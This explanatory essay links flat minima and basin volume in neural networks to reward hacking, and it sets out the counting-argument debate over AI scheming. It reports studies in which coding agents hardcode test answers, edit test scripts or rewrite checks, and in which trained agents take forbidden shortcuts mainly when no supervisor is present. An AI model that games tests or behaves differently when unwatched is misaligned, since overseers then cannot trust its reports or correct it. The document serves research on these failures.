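# Flat Minima and Reward Hacking: Choosing Between Equal Solutions and Choosing a Higher-Paying Exploit

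## Loss, reward, exploits and flatness

A flat minimum is a setting of a neural network's parameters where the network makes few errors and small changes to the parameters do little damage. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied flat minima as a possible reason why networks do well on data they never saw in training. Reward hacking occurs in reinforcement learning, a different kind of training, when a system learns to collect reward in a way its designers did not want. Both subjects concern which of several solutions training reaches. A network can reach the same low error by memorizing its examples or by learning the rule behind them, and flatness may then affect which of the two it learns. A system that hacks its reward often scores higher than one that behaves as intended, and the role of flatness is less clear in that case.

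### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A complete list of their values, usually written θ or w, is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, which means billions of dimensions for a large language model. Training moves the network from a poor point in this space to a better one.

In ordinary supervised learning, the training loss measures how good a point in parameter space is. It is averaged over the training examples, and is large when the network's outputs differ from the right answers and near zero when they match. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses half the squared distance between the output and the right answer. The loss gives every point a height, and a minimum is the bottom of a valley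 in the resulting landscape.

Gradient descent is the standard way down. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and each training step moves the parameters a short distance against it:

θ(next) = θ − η · g(θ)

Here g is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Calculating g over all the data at every step would take too much computing power, so practitioners estimate it from a small random batch of examples. Gradient descent with this estimate is called stochastic gradient descent. The estimate is correct on average, but its error at each step acts as noise. Corlouer and colleagues explain that the variance of this noise is inversely proportional to the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves the typical error. The noise is also stronger in some directions than in others and varies across the landscape.

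Without noise, the network would settle at the bottom of the first valley it entered. Noise keeps it moving, and the wider the valley, the farther it can move before the loss rises.

### Policies, proxy rewards and the coding agent

Reinforcement learning uses rewards, so it does not need right answers to copy. Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that observes its environment, chooses actions and receives numerical rewards. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In a language model, the network itself is the policy, since it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. A policy's return is the average total reward it collects. Many definitions also apply a discount factor, which makes a reward count for less the longer the agent takes to reach it. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a final reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 after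 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

A coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands to write software, is a good example. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) builds training tasks for such agents from real changes to projects on GitHub. An automated pipeline separates each change into the repair and its tests, then restores the project to its broken state. The agent must then repair the project. A script runs the tests, and its pass-or-fail result is the reward. The pipeline accepts a script only if it fails on the broken project and passes on the repaired one. The agent's return is the share of tasks on which the tests pass, if a pass counts as 1, a failure counts as 0 and there is no discount for the number of steps.

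The designers want working repairs, but the script can only check whether the tests pass. The reward computed in training is therefore a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers care about. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a policy's return on the true reward from its return on the proxy, and training has access only to the proxy return.

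The agent can then earn the reward either by repairing the fault or by getting the tests to pass without repairing it. A parameter setting that produces the first behavior is an intended solution, and one that produces the second is an exploit. The methods the Qwen Team lists include looking up the original repair, altering the tests or the script that runs them, and fitting the program to the tests the agent can see.

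Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, made reward hacking easy so they could measure it. They gave coding agents a folder containing a problem statement, a blank solution file, a file of test cases and a script that runs the tests, all of which the agents could edit. They also held back up to 30% of the tests without telling the agents. A program that just lists the expected answers to the visible tests will pass those tests but usually fail the hidden ones. On 145 clearly specified problems, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5) hardcoded test answers once, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4) did so three times, and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 2.5 Pro) never did, though it once modified the testing script. On nine other problems with faulty tests, such as tests that accepted only one of several valid answers, Codex hardcoded answers four times, Claude Code three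 times and Gemini CLI twice.

Real models therefore mix intended solutions with exploits. The same network repaired most of what it could and occasionally cheated. Claude Code also wrote many partial solutions, such as programs that return a fixed guess for large inputs, which Gabor and colleagues classed as undesirable but not as clear reward hacking. "The intended solution" and "the exploit" are simplified endpoints that let us compare two points in the landscape.

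### Regret, and why a flat maximum is a flat minimum

Supervised learning pushes a loss down, while reinforcement learning pushes a return up. To bring the two together, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, work with regret, the best achievable return minus the actual return:

G(w) = R_max − R(w)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coding agent's intended solution passes the tests on 80% of tasks, the exploit passes on 95%, and no parameter setting does better than the exploit. The intended solution then has a return of 0.80 and a regret of 0.15, while the exploit has a return of 0.95 and a regret of 0. Regret here means a single parameter setting's shortfall from the best possible return, though textbooks also use the word for the total shortfall over a course of learning.

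Since R_max is a constant, any change that raises the return lowers the regret by the same amount. The gradients of the two are therefore equal and opposite, as are their curvatures, so a "flat maximum" of return is the same point as a "flat minimum" of regret. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) gets the same result by defining the loss as the training objective with its sign reversed, and refers to flat reward regions and flat minima interchangeably.

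This regret is defined on the proxy reward, so an exploit that gets the highest possible proxy reward has zero regret, even if its programs are useless.

Reinforcement learning still differs from supervised learning in practice because the agent's own policy generates the data. Training therefore estimates the gradient from a sample of the agent's attempts and makes the choices in the better-scoring attempts more probable. This sampling adds noise, as does the choice of tasks in a batch.

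### Sharpness

At the bottom of a smooth valley the slope is zero in every direction, so the first thing that distinguishes one minimum from another, apart from its depth, is how quickly the ground curves upward. With a single parameter, the second derivative of the loss measures this. With many parameters one needs the Hessian, the matrix of all the second derivatives, whose entry in row i and column j records how the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j moves. For a small shift δ away from a minimum θ*, the loss is approximately

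L(θ* + δ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian and the last term adds up the effects of the curvature in all directions.

Suppose two bowl-shaped loss functions of one parameter, w, both have a minimum of 0 at w = 0. The first has curvature 1, so its loss is ½w². The second has curvature 100, so its loss is 50w². At a loss of 0.5, the first bowl extends from −1 to 1, a width of 2, and the second from −0.1 to 0.1, a width of 0.2. The second is ten times narrower because width at a given loss is inversely proportional to the square root of curvature. Moving w from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 in the first bowl and by 0.5 in the second, a hundred times as much.

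Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that researchers use "flatness" for both comparisons. Some fix a height and measure the width, and others fix a distance and measure the largest rise within it. Kim and colleagues do the second, defining sharpness as the largest increase in loss that any shift up to a given length can cause. For small shifts, this depends on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the steepest direction.

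For a network with a billion parameters, the Hessian of the loss has a billion eigenvalues, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions. According to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), sharp minima have a significant number of large positive eigenvalues, while flat minima have mostly small ones. Ranking two minima requires reducing these to a single number, typically the largest eigenvalue or their sum, and the choice can change the ranking.

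A more awkward problem, which Dinh and colleagues made well known, is that sharpness is meaningful only for a given way of writing down the parameters. In many common networks, one can multiply the weights of one layer by 10 and divide those of the next by 10 without changing any output. The curvature then falls by a factor of 100 along the first layer's weights and rises by the same factor along the second's. By choosing the factor, Dinh and colleagues could make any minimum with nonzero curvature look as sharp as they liked without changing the network's behavior. The same thing happens with the two bowls. If the second is measured in units a tenth the size, its curvature drops from 100 to 1. Sharpness is therefore not a property of behavior alone, though it can still affect where training goes, because training uses one particular way of writing down the parameters.

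### Basin volume

Curvature is measured at a single point, whereas basin volume is the amount of parameter space around a minimum in which the loss stays below a chosen level. For the two bowls, with the level at 0.5, the volumes are the widths, 2 and 0.2. In reinforcement learning, the definition uses regret instead of loss, so the basin of an intended solution contains all the nearby parameter settings of the coding agent that pass the tests almost as often.

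In high dimensions, modest differences in width become enormous differences in volume. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, note that a minimum twice as flat along each of N parameters has 2^N times the volume. If the sharp bowl were ten times narrower along only 100 parameters, its volume would be 10^100 times smaller. Measured values are even more extreme. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance that randomly initialized parameters would land in the neighborhood of Pythia 31M, a small language model, at roughly 1 in 10^360,000,000. They counted only nearby settings whose predictions almost match the trained model's.

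Volume and curvature often match, but they can differ, because only volume depends on the loss level at which it is measured. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a one-parameter example, the loss c²w² + w⁴ with c very small. Near the minimum, the first term dominates and the basin looks extremely flat. If c is 0.01, the curvature there implies a width of 2 at a loss of 0.0001. The true width is about 0.2, because the w⁴ term dominates at that height and makes the walls steeper, so measuring only the Hessian would overestimate the width tenfold.

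The learning coefficient, λ, describes how fast volume changes with the level. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that when the level is already close to the minimum, raising it by a factor c multiplies the volume by c^λ. In an ordinary bowl that curves upward in all N directions, λ is N/2. Directions in which the loss rises more slowly than this, or not at all, lower λ.

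Parameters that have no effect are also a problem for measuring volume. Scherlis and Belrose found, for example, that some pixels were never used in a set of digit images, so the weights attached to them could take any value and the basin had infinite volume. They weight each region by the probability that random initialization would land there, which keeps the total finite. "Basin" can also mean the whole area from which descent leads to a given minimum, which can be much larger than the low-loss region meant here.

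### Two bowls of unequal depth

In classification, the memorizing network and the generalizing one can both bring the training loss close to zero. Their bowls are equally deep, but a difference in width could still favor one over the other. The coding agent's two bowls differ in depth. With the invented numbers above, the lowest regret is 0.15 for the intended solution and 0 for the exploit.

Suppose the intended solution has the wide bowl, with regret 0.15 + ½w², and the exploit has the narrow one, with regret 50w², where w is the distance from the bottom of each. The range of settings with regret below 0.2 is five times as wide for the intended solution as for the exploit. If the threshold drops to 0.1, no settings in the intended solution's bowl qualify, because its minimum regret is 0.15. Its greater width therefore helps only if training can end at settings with regret above 0.15.

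The example makes two assumptions that favor flatness. The first is that the exploit has the narrower bowl, which nothing guarantees. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often corresponds to sharp maxima of the proxy reward, but they acknowledge that their theory does not cover regions that are flat and wrong. The second assumption is that the intended solution has a bowl of its own. If a downhill path leads from it to the exploit, it is not a minimum. Even if both assumptions hold, the classification argument does not simply carry over, because it concerns equally deep bowls, where width may decide between them. The exploit's bowl is deeper, so we also need to know how much extra depth, if any, a difference in width can outweigh.

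## The flat-minimum argument when solutions have equal loss

A network with more parameters than training examples can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. Classical statistics suggested that such a network would memorize its data and do badly on new cases, yet large networks usually generalize. One explanation builds on the equally deep bowls of classification and has five steps:

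1. A large network has many parameter settings that fit its training data.
2. Some of these settings memorize and others generalize, but both kinds reach the same near-zero training loss.
3. The generalizing settings occupy much more of the parameter space.
4. Training ends in a low-loss region with a probability roughly proportional to the region's volume.
5. Training therefore usually finds a setting that generalizes.

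Steps 3 and 4 together are the volume hypothesis, a name from *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023). Flatness matters at step 3 because a minimum flat in many directions usually has a large volume. The conclusion depends just as much on step 2, which is easy to overlook because classifiers satisfy it so readily.

### How the loss cancels

The argument is clearest in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every parameter setting before any data arrive. It then multiplies each setting's prior probability by the probability that setting gives the observed labels, and rescales the results to add up to 1. These rescaled probabilities are the posterior. Scherlis and Belrose note that many training losses are negative log-likelihoods, so a lower loss means the setting gives the observed labels a higher probability.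 If L is the average of such a loss over n training examples, a setting's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL).

Now take a region A of generalizing settings and a region B of memorizing ones, and suppose the loss is about the same throughout each region. Let V be the prior probability of a region, which is its volume if the prior is uniform. The posterior odds are

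P(A | data) / P(B | data) = (V_A / V_B) · e^(n(L_B − L_A))

If L_A and L_B are equal, the exponent is zero and the last factor is 1. The odds are then V_A / V_B, so a region with a million times the volume is a million times as likely.

The losses need not match exactly. With 10,000 training examples, a memorizing network whose average loss is lower by 0.001 is favored by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. That is small compared with the ratios of volume in high-dimensional spaces, which can have thousands of digits.

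In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) assign a function a likelihood of 1 if it gets every training label right and 0 otherwise. By this definition, all functions that fit the training labels have exactly the same likelihood, so any difference in their posterior probabilities comes from the prior.

Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner, so step 4 needs its own support. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that it would behave like one, at a temperature proportional to the strength of its noise, if that noise were equally strong everywhere and in every direction. Real training noise varies with both position and direction. Scherlis and Belrose show that, even in a simple bowl, gradient descent squeezes parameters together much faster along steep directions than along flat ones, so their distribution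 inside the basin differs from the Bayesian one. They therefore consider the fully Bayesian version of the hypothesis likely false. They defend a weaker version, which is enough for the argument here, in which only the total probability of ending in each basin has to match its prior volume.

### Poisoned networks

If bad solutions did not exist, or lay far from where training starts, there would be nothing for volume to explain. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, went looking for them. The team, which included Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland, "poisoned" the loss with a second term that rewarded the network for misclassifying a separate set of examples:

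poisoned loss = (1 − β) · (loss on the training set) + β · (penalty for being right on the poison set)

Here β is the share of poison examples in each batch. A large enough network can bring both terms close to zero. It then fits the original training set but fails on other data.

Ordinary training reached 98.5% test accuracy on the "swiss roll", a toy problem with two classes of points. The poisoned networks had near-perfect training accuracy but scored below 53% on test data, where random guessing gives 50%. Huang and colleagues started the poisoned search from points along the path of ordinary training and found bad minima close to every one. The same method worked on photographs of house numbers. Both networks classified all the training images correctly, but the ordinary one scored 97.1% on test images and the poisoned one 28.2%. These results establish steps 1 and 2.

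For step 3, the team measured how far they could move from each minimum in 3,000 random directions before the training loss passed 0.1, and used these distances to calculate the volume of each basin. On the house-number dataset, the good basins were at least 10^10,000 times as large as the bad ones.

The exact figure is unreliable. Scherlis and Belrose found that this method, with high probability, gives volumes millions of orders of magnitude too small, because random directions almost always miss the few in which a basin extends farthest. Their own method samples flat directions more often and counts only parameter settings whose predictions nearly match the original network's. They applied it to a 3.4-million-parameter image classifier, and the poisoned version again ended with the smaller volume. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume, because poisoning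 had slowed its learning and its loss was still higher. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's only after about 30,000 steps, as it began to overfit. Comparing volumes is therefore informative about generalization only once both networks fit the data about equally well.

Step 3 also has exceptions. Fan and colleagues confirmed that adding wrongly labeled examples usually leads to smaller basins, but they also compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labeled data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network trained on all 60,000 images scored 97.7% on the test set, against 67.5% for one trained on 60 images. Both networks fit a set of 60 images well. But when the loss was computed on only 60 images, the network trained on all 60,000 had the smaller basin, and training on the small set never reached it. This supports step 4, since training went to the larger basin,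 but it also shows that the largest basin does not always contain the best solution. In an arithmetic task, they also saw the basin shrink steadily while test accuracy rose and training loss barely changed.

Huang and colleagues built a task in which the sensible solution is a sharp minimum. A circle separates two classes of points, but it passes so close to some points that a small change in the parameters would misclassify those points. Trained networks learned odd boundaries around individual points instead of the circle, so Step 3 depends on the task.

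The argument also depends on the architecture. A linear model and a small image network with about as many parameters both fit all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, but the linear model scored 49% on test images, compared with 92% for the network. *Neural Redshift* (2024) argues that the term "loss landscape" is misleading for this reason. Random sampling still found good solutions with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions.

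### Random guessing against gradient descent

If volume explains generalization, then picking weights at random from those that fit the data should work about as well as gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues tested this with a network that sorted MNIST digits into even and odd. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images, starting from new random weights each time, and recorded how it labeled 100 test images. They also drew a million samples from a Bayesian posterior, using an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

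There are about 10^30 ways to label the 100 images, yet both methods mostly produced the same small set of labelings. The 913 labelings that appeared in both samples made up 97.70% of the gradient descent runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, since only 5,051 labelings of 100 images contain at most two mistakes, and any two accurate methods would mostly stay among them. The two methods also usually gave a particular labeling probabilities within a factor of ten of each other, which is stronger evidence that they favor the same labelings.

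Chiang and colleagues avoided the infinite-width approximation by using a "guess and check" procedure. They drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, kept the network if it classified all the training images correctly, and otherwise tried again. Guessing quickly becomes too slow as the data grow, so they used two classes and between 2 and 32 training images. The guessed networks were about as accurate on test images as networks trained by gradient descent.

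Guessed networks matched those trained by gradient descent only when their losses were equal. In slides for a talk on the work, Chiang and colleagues explain that they compared networks only within narrow bands of training loss, after correcting for the size of the weights. Without the bands, gradient descent did much better, because most guessed networks had higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem. Chiang and colleagues had started gradient descent from the same large random weights they used for guessing. Such weights produce extreme outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the training labels are right, and learning nearly stops. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, gradient descent from these weights averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images, and guessing averaged 82.8%. With a standard starting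 scale, gradient descent rose to 96.3% and guessing stayed about the same. Peleg and Hein conclude that, with so little training data, the functions that generalize best take up only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

The amount of data matters a great deal. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so volume is a count of weight settings. They used a random walk to estimate how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, which let them handle all ten classes and up to 600 training images. For the basic version of their network, the table gives the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training images, alongside the average for gradient descent. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

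| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent's advantage on MNIST fell from 30 to 13.5 percentage points. It shrank in most other comparisons too, though in a deeper network on MNIST it grew again between 300 and 600 images. At 600 images, volume accounts for most but not all of the accuracy. These networks are also tiny by current standards.

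*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that random solutions can generalize. It considers a large network of width W and depth D, with parameters chosen uniformly from all the settings that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the error shrinks roughly as wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is because the large network can reproduce the small one in an enormous number of ways, since most of its parameters are then free to vary. If the small network is 10 units wide and 3 layers deep and the large one is 1,000 wide and 10 deep, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million parameters. The theorem proves step 3 for data with a simple explanation, but it covers random choice, not gradient descent, so step 4 still rests on experiments.

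### Rescaling the weights

The rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues is a problem for step 3, because it is hard to see how flatness could explain generalization if flatness depends on how the network is parameterized.

Huang and colleagues reply that one should judge a change in a weight relative to the weight's size. A shift of 1 is large for a weight of 0.1 but small for a weight of 100. They therefore rescale each group of weights to a standard length before plotting the landscape, which removes the effect of trivial rescalings.

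The objection affects volume less than curvature, but it still applies. Multiplying one weight by 10 and dividing another by 10 stretches a basin in one direction and squeezes it equally in the other, so its volume stays the same. Rescaling whole layers this way can change the volume, because layers often differ in size. If the enlarged layer has 1,000 more parameters than the reduced one, the volume grows by a factor of 10^1,000. The weighting by random initialization that Scherlis and Belrose use limits this problem, because a rescaled copy with enormous weights then adds very little to the total.

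Mingard and colleagues go further and add up the probability of every parameter setting that produces the same function. The total includes every rescaled copy, so it no longer matters which copy training finds. The total still depends on the distribution used to draw the parameters, although Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasonable choices of distribution made little difference.

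The rescaling objection therefore refutes the claim that a sharp minimum must generalize badly. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that training tends to find functions that occupy a large total volume of weight space, because training starts from a particular distribution of weights.

### The counting argument for scheming

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope brought this debate to AI alignment in their essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. The essay disputes an argument about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to pursue others. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, had written that a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and behave well in training as a means to it. By this argument, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers, so we should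 expect training to produce a schemer, other things equal.

Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks always overfit. Their example is a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit all 992 answers, and almost all of them get most other sums wrong, yet the network learned to add. Belrose and Pope cite the poisoned networks as evidence that networks can also represent the bad functions, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain the result. They conclude that the mistake is treating every possible outcome as equally likely.

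Carlsmith commented on a draft that he finds another version, which he calls the "hazy" counting argument, more compelling. Without attempting a count, he argues only that a model could become a schemer in many ways while still getting high reward, so the possibility deserves real weight unless there is some reason training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope reply that one could have said the same about overfitting, and that experience has shown that worry to be wrong.

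Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that the overfitting example counts the wrong things. If some data points lie on a straight line, many different programs can draw that line, and one can add any amount of useless code to each. When all of these count, instead of the line counting as one solution, they can easily outnumber the countless ways to memorize the points. Hubinger agreed that counting functions does not work, but said the counting arguments he favors had always been about parameter settings. A critic objected that nobody knows enough about parameter settings to count them. Hubinger answered that he uses simplified stand-ins, such as a prior that favors small circuits or fast programs.

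Both sides therefore accept that volume in parameter space matters and the number of functions does not. The overfitting example refutes the simple counting argument, but it does not show whether schemers or non-schemers occupy more volume. The poisoned-network experiments do not show this either, because they compared only good and bad classifiers.

### Where a higher-paying exploit breaks the analogy

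Belrose and Pope's analogy compares solutions that do equally well in training. Memorizing and generalizing networks both fit the training labels, and Carlsmith's schemers and non-schemers both get high reward. But the coding agent's exploit passes the tests on more tasks than the intended solution does, so step 2 is false.

Equal loss is unusually easy to reach in classification. Peleg and Hein point out that, in a common type of network, once every training label is right, multiplying the weights of any layer by a large number pushes the loss toward zero without changing any classification. A generalizing network can therefore match the near-zero loss of a memorizing one. The coding agent has no similar option, because larger weights in its last layer would make it more certain of the actions it already prefers but would not enable it to repair the faults it misses.

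When regret replaces loss, the exponential factor in the odds no longer cancels, and it favors the exploit. The intended solution may still have the larger volume, as step 3 requires, but that was enough to favor it only because the scores were equal. Scherlis and Belrose include the same condition in their definition of the volume hypothesis, in which volume is the main influence on the outcome "other than the loss".

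The poisoned networks are an example of training with unequal scores. Once Huang and colleagues added the poison term, the generalizing solution scored worse than the bad ones, and gradient descent found the bad ones even though their basins on the original loss were far smaller. But the difference in score was large, because the penalty grows without limit as a network's confidence in the right answer on a poison example increases. The experiment shows that a large enough advantage in score can overcome a huge disadvantage in volume, but it does not show how small that advantage could be.

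## When an exploit earns more reward, and when it only ties

The difference in score was large for the poisoned networks. A coding agent's exploit may have a much smaller advantage, and on many tasks it has none. If the agent could have fixed the fault, it gains nothing by tampering with the tests, because passing earns a reward of 1 either way. So the claim that exploits earn strictly more is about the average over tasks, and whether it holds depends on how well the agent can do the tasks honestly.

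### The return gap, task by task

The return gap is the exploit's return minus the intended solution's return on the training tasks. With a pass-or-fail reward and no discount, it is a simple average:

return gap = average over tasks of (e − h)

Here h is the probability that an honest attempt at the task passes, and e is the exploit's expected reward on the same task.

Suppose that the intended solution again passes 80% of tasks, but that the exploit now works on 98% of them, whether or not the agent could have repaired the fault. Out of 1,000 tasks, the two compare as follows:

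| | Exploit works | Exploit fails |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt passes | 784 tasks: tie | 16 tasks: exploit earns 1 less |
| Honest attempt fails | 196 tasks: exploit earns 1 more | 4 tasks: tie |

The gap is (196 − 16)/1,000, or 0.18. Nearly four-fifths of the tasks don't contribute to it, and the exploit's whole advantage comes from tasks the agent cannot do honestly.

These ties break easily. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an exploit that takes 5 steps earns 0.95 and a repair that takes 15 earns 0.86, even though both pass. Ties also break when honest repair is unreliable. An 80% pass rate can mean that the agent always repairs 800 faults and never repairs the other 200, or that it repairs each fault in eight attempts out of ten. The gap is 0.18 in both cases, but in the second the exploit has a higher expected reward on every task.

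Whether an exploit earns more reward than honest work or only ties with it affects training. Many recent studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and makes those with above-average reward more likely. When every attempt in the group earns the same reward, none is above average, so training on that group favors neither honest work nor cheating.

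### Exploiting only after an honest failure

An agent need not choose between always repairing and always cheating. A conditional exploiter tries an honest repair, checks whether the tests pass, and cheats only if they fail. With the numbers above it passes

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.98 = 0.996

of the tasks, more than either the intended solution or constant cheating. Its return gap is (1 − h) · e when every task has the same h and e. This is never negative, because cheating replaces only attempts that would have earned nothing.

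The table shows what happens as honest skill changes and the exploit keeps working on 98% of tasks.

| Honest pass rate | Gap of always exploiting | Gap of exploiting after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.38 | 0.392 |
| 80% | 0.18 | 0.196 |
| 97% | 0.01 | 0.029 |
| 99% | −0.01 | 0.010 |

Raising the honest pass rate therefore reduces the incentive to cheat, and above 98%, constant cheating earns less reward than honest work. The conditional exploiter keeps a small advantage until honest work passes every task. If the designers replace the solved tasks with harder ones and the honest pass rate drops to 60%, both kinds of cheating have a larger advantage over honest work than they had at the start.

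Real models sometimes behave this way. In the tests by Gabor and colleagues, Codex hardcoded answers mostly on the few problems whose tests were faulty. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in OpenAI's o4-mini. Its task gives a model a few numbers and asks for an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals a target. The model returns one file with its answer and another with the code that checks it, so it can also pass by rewriting the check. o4-mini occasionally did this when it could not find a correct expression, and about 1.2% of its passing solutions were hacks.

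Khalifa and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate o4-mini's solutions, a few of which were hacks, then trained them on new problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. In the final evaluation, one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacked on over 96% of problems. Its rate of correct answers fell as hacking increased, so it had stopped producing solutions it could once find.

Reward may have done little to prevent this because the two exploiters earn almost the same amount. The conditional exploiter's advantage over constant cheating is h · (1 − e), which is only 0.016 in the example. If the exploit never fails, the advantage is zero, and an agent that solves 80% of its tasks and cheats on the rest earns exactly as much as one that cheats on all of them. The equal-loss argument could then apply to the choice between these two, though not to the choice between the intended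 solution and either of them.

### When an exploit is caught

A penalty for detected hacks can make an exploit that would otherwise tie with honest work earn less than it. Khalifa and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a failed check and 1 − p for a detected hack, with p set to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. In the coding example, even the smallest penalty lowers the return of constant cheating from 0.98 to 0.735, below the 0.80 of honest work. The conditional exploiter still earns 0.947, because it hacks only the tasks it cannot solve, where a detected hack earns 0.75 and a failed check earns 0. It keeps its advantage over honest work until p reaches 1.

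All three penalties brought hacking in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct below 20%, and correct answers kept improving during training. That is a large reduction, but the model could still be hacking when it can't solve a problem. In a separate run, the team removed the hacks from the imitation data, and the same model learned to solve about 78% of problems with almost no hacking. A model that solves that many could hack on most of the other 22% or so and still have a hacking rate below 20%.

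A penalty also works only where someone detects the hack. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small grid game with this property, called Absent Supervisor. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. A shortcut crosses a forbidden tile, where the agent loses 30 points if a supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. The supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. If the shortcut saves four steps, always taking it loses an average of 11 points per episode compared with the safe route, while taking it only when unsupervised gains an average of 2. A score hidden from the agent subtracts the 30 points every time the agent crosses the tile.

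In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these games into text and trained Qwen2.5 models on them. In Absent Supervisor, two of three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model ended with a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. An agent that always took the shortcut would lose an average of 15 points to the penalty, so its visible reward could not exceed 35. The larger model must therefore have avoided the shortcut in many supervised episodes, and the 15-point gap between its visible and hidden rewards suggests that it took the shortcut in nearly all the unsupervised ones. Its training had not finished, but it had already come close to the conditional exploit.

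### What it means for a proxy to be hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁ be a policy's return on the proxy reward and J₂ its return on the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. For example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. A reward for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot must either clean a room or leave it.

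Both inequalities are strict, so a tie does not count. In the coding example, suppose the true reward is 1 for a working repair and 0 for anything else. Constant cheating raises the proxy return from 0.80 to 0.98 and cuts the true return from 0.80 to 0, which satisfies the definition. Conditional exploiting raises the proxy return to 0.996 but leaves the true return at 0.80, since the agent still makes every repair it can. The honest policy and the conditional exploit therefore do not make the proxy hackable unless a false pass is worse than an honest failure. A false pass often is worse, because nobody looks for the fault afterward.

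Skalse and colleagues then prove that almost every proxy is hackable. If the agent may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation, so the return from each reward increases in a fixed direction in the space of these frequencies. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change in the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy does not avoid this problem. For a finite list of policies, however, nontrivial unhackable proxies always exist. The proofs cover environments with finitely many states and actions.

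An agent that uses the exploit on a random fraction α of tasks and works honestly on the rest has a return of 0.80 + 0.18α. This return rises linearly with α, so the intended solution is not a local maximum among all possible policies. Any valley between the two solutions must come from the way the network's parameters produce its behavior.

Nearly all proxies are hackable, so knowing that a proxy is hackable is of little use in predicting what will happen in a particular training run. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A proxy is hackable if some worse policy has a higher proxy return, however small the gain and whether or not training would reach that policy. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, but the existence of a policy that does so and leaves the dishes dirty is enough to make a dishwashing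 reward hackable.

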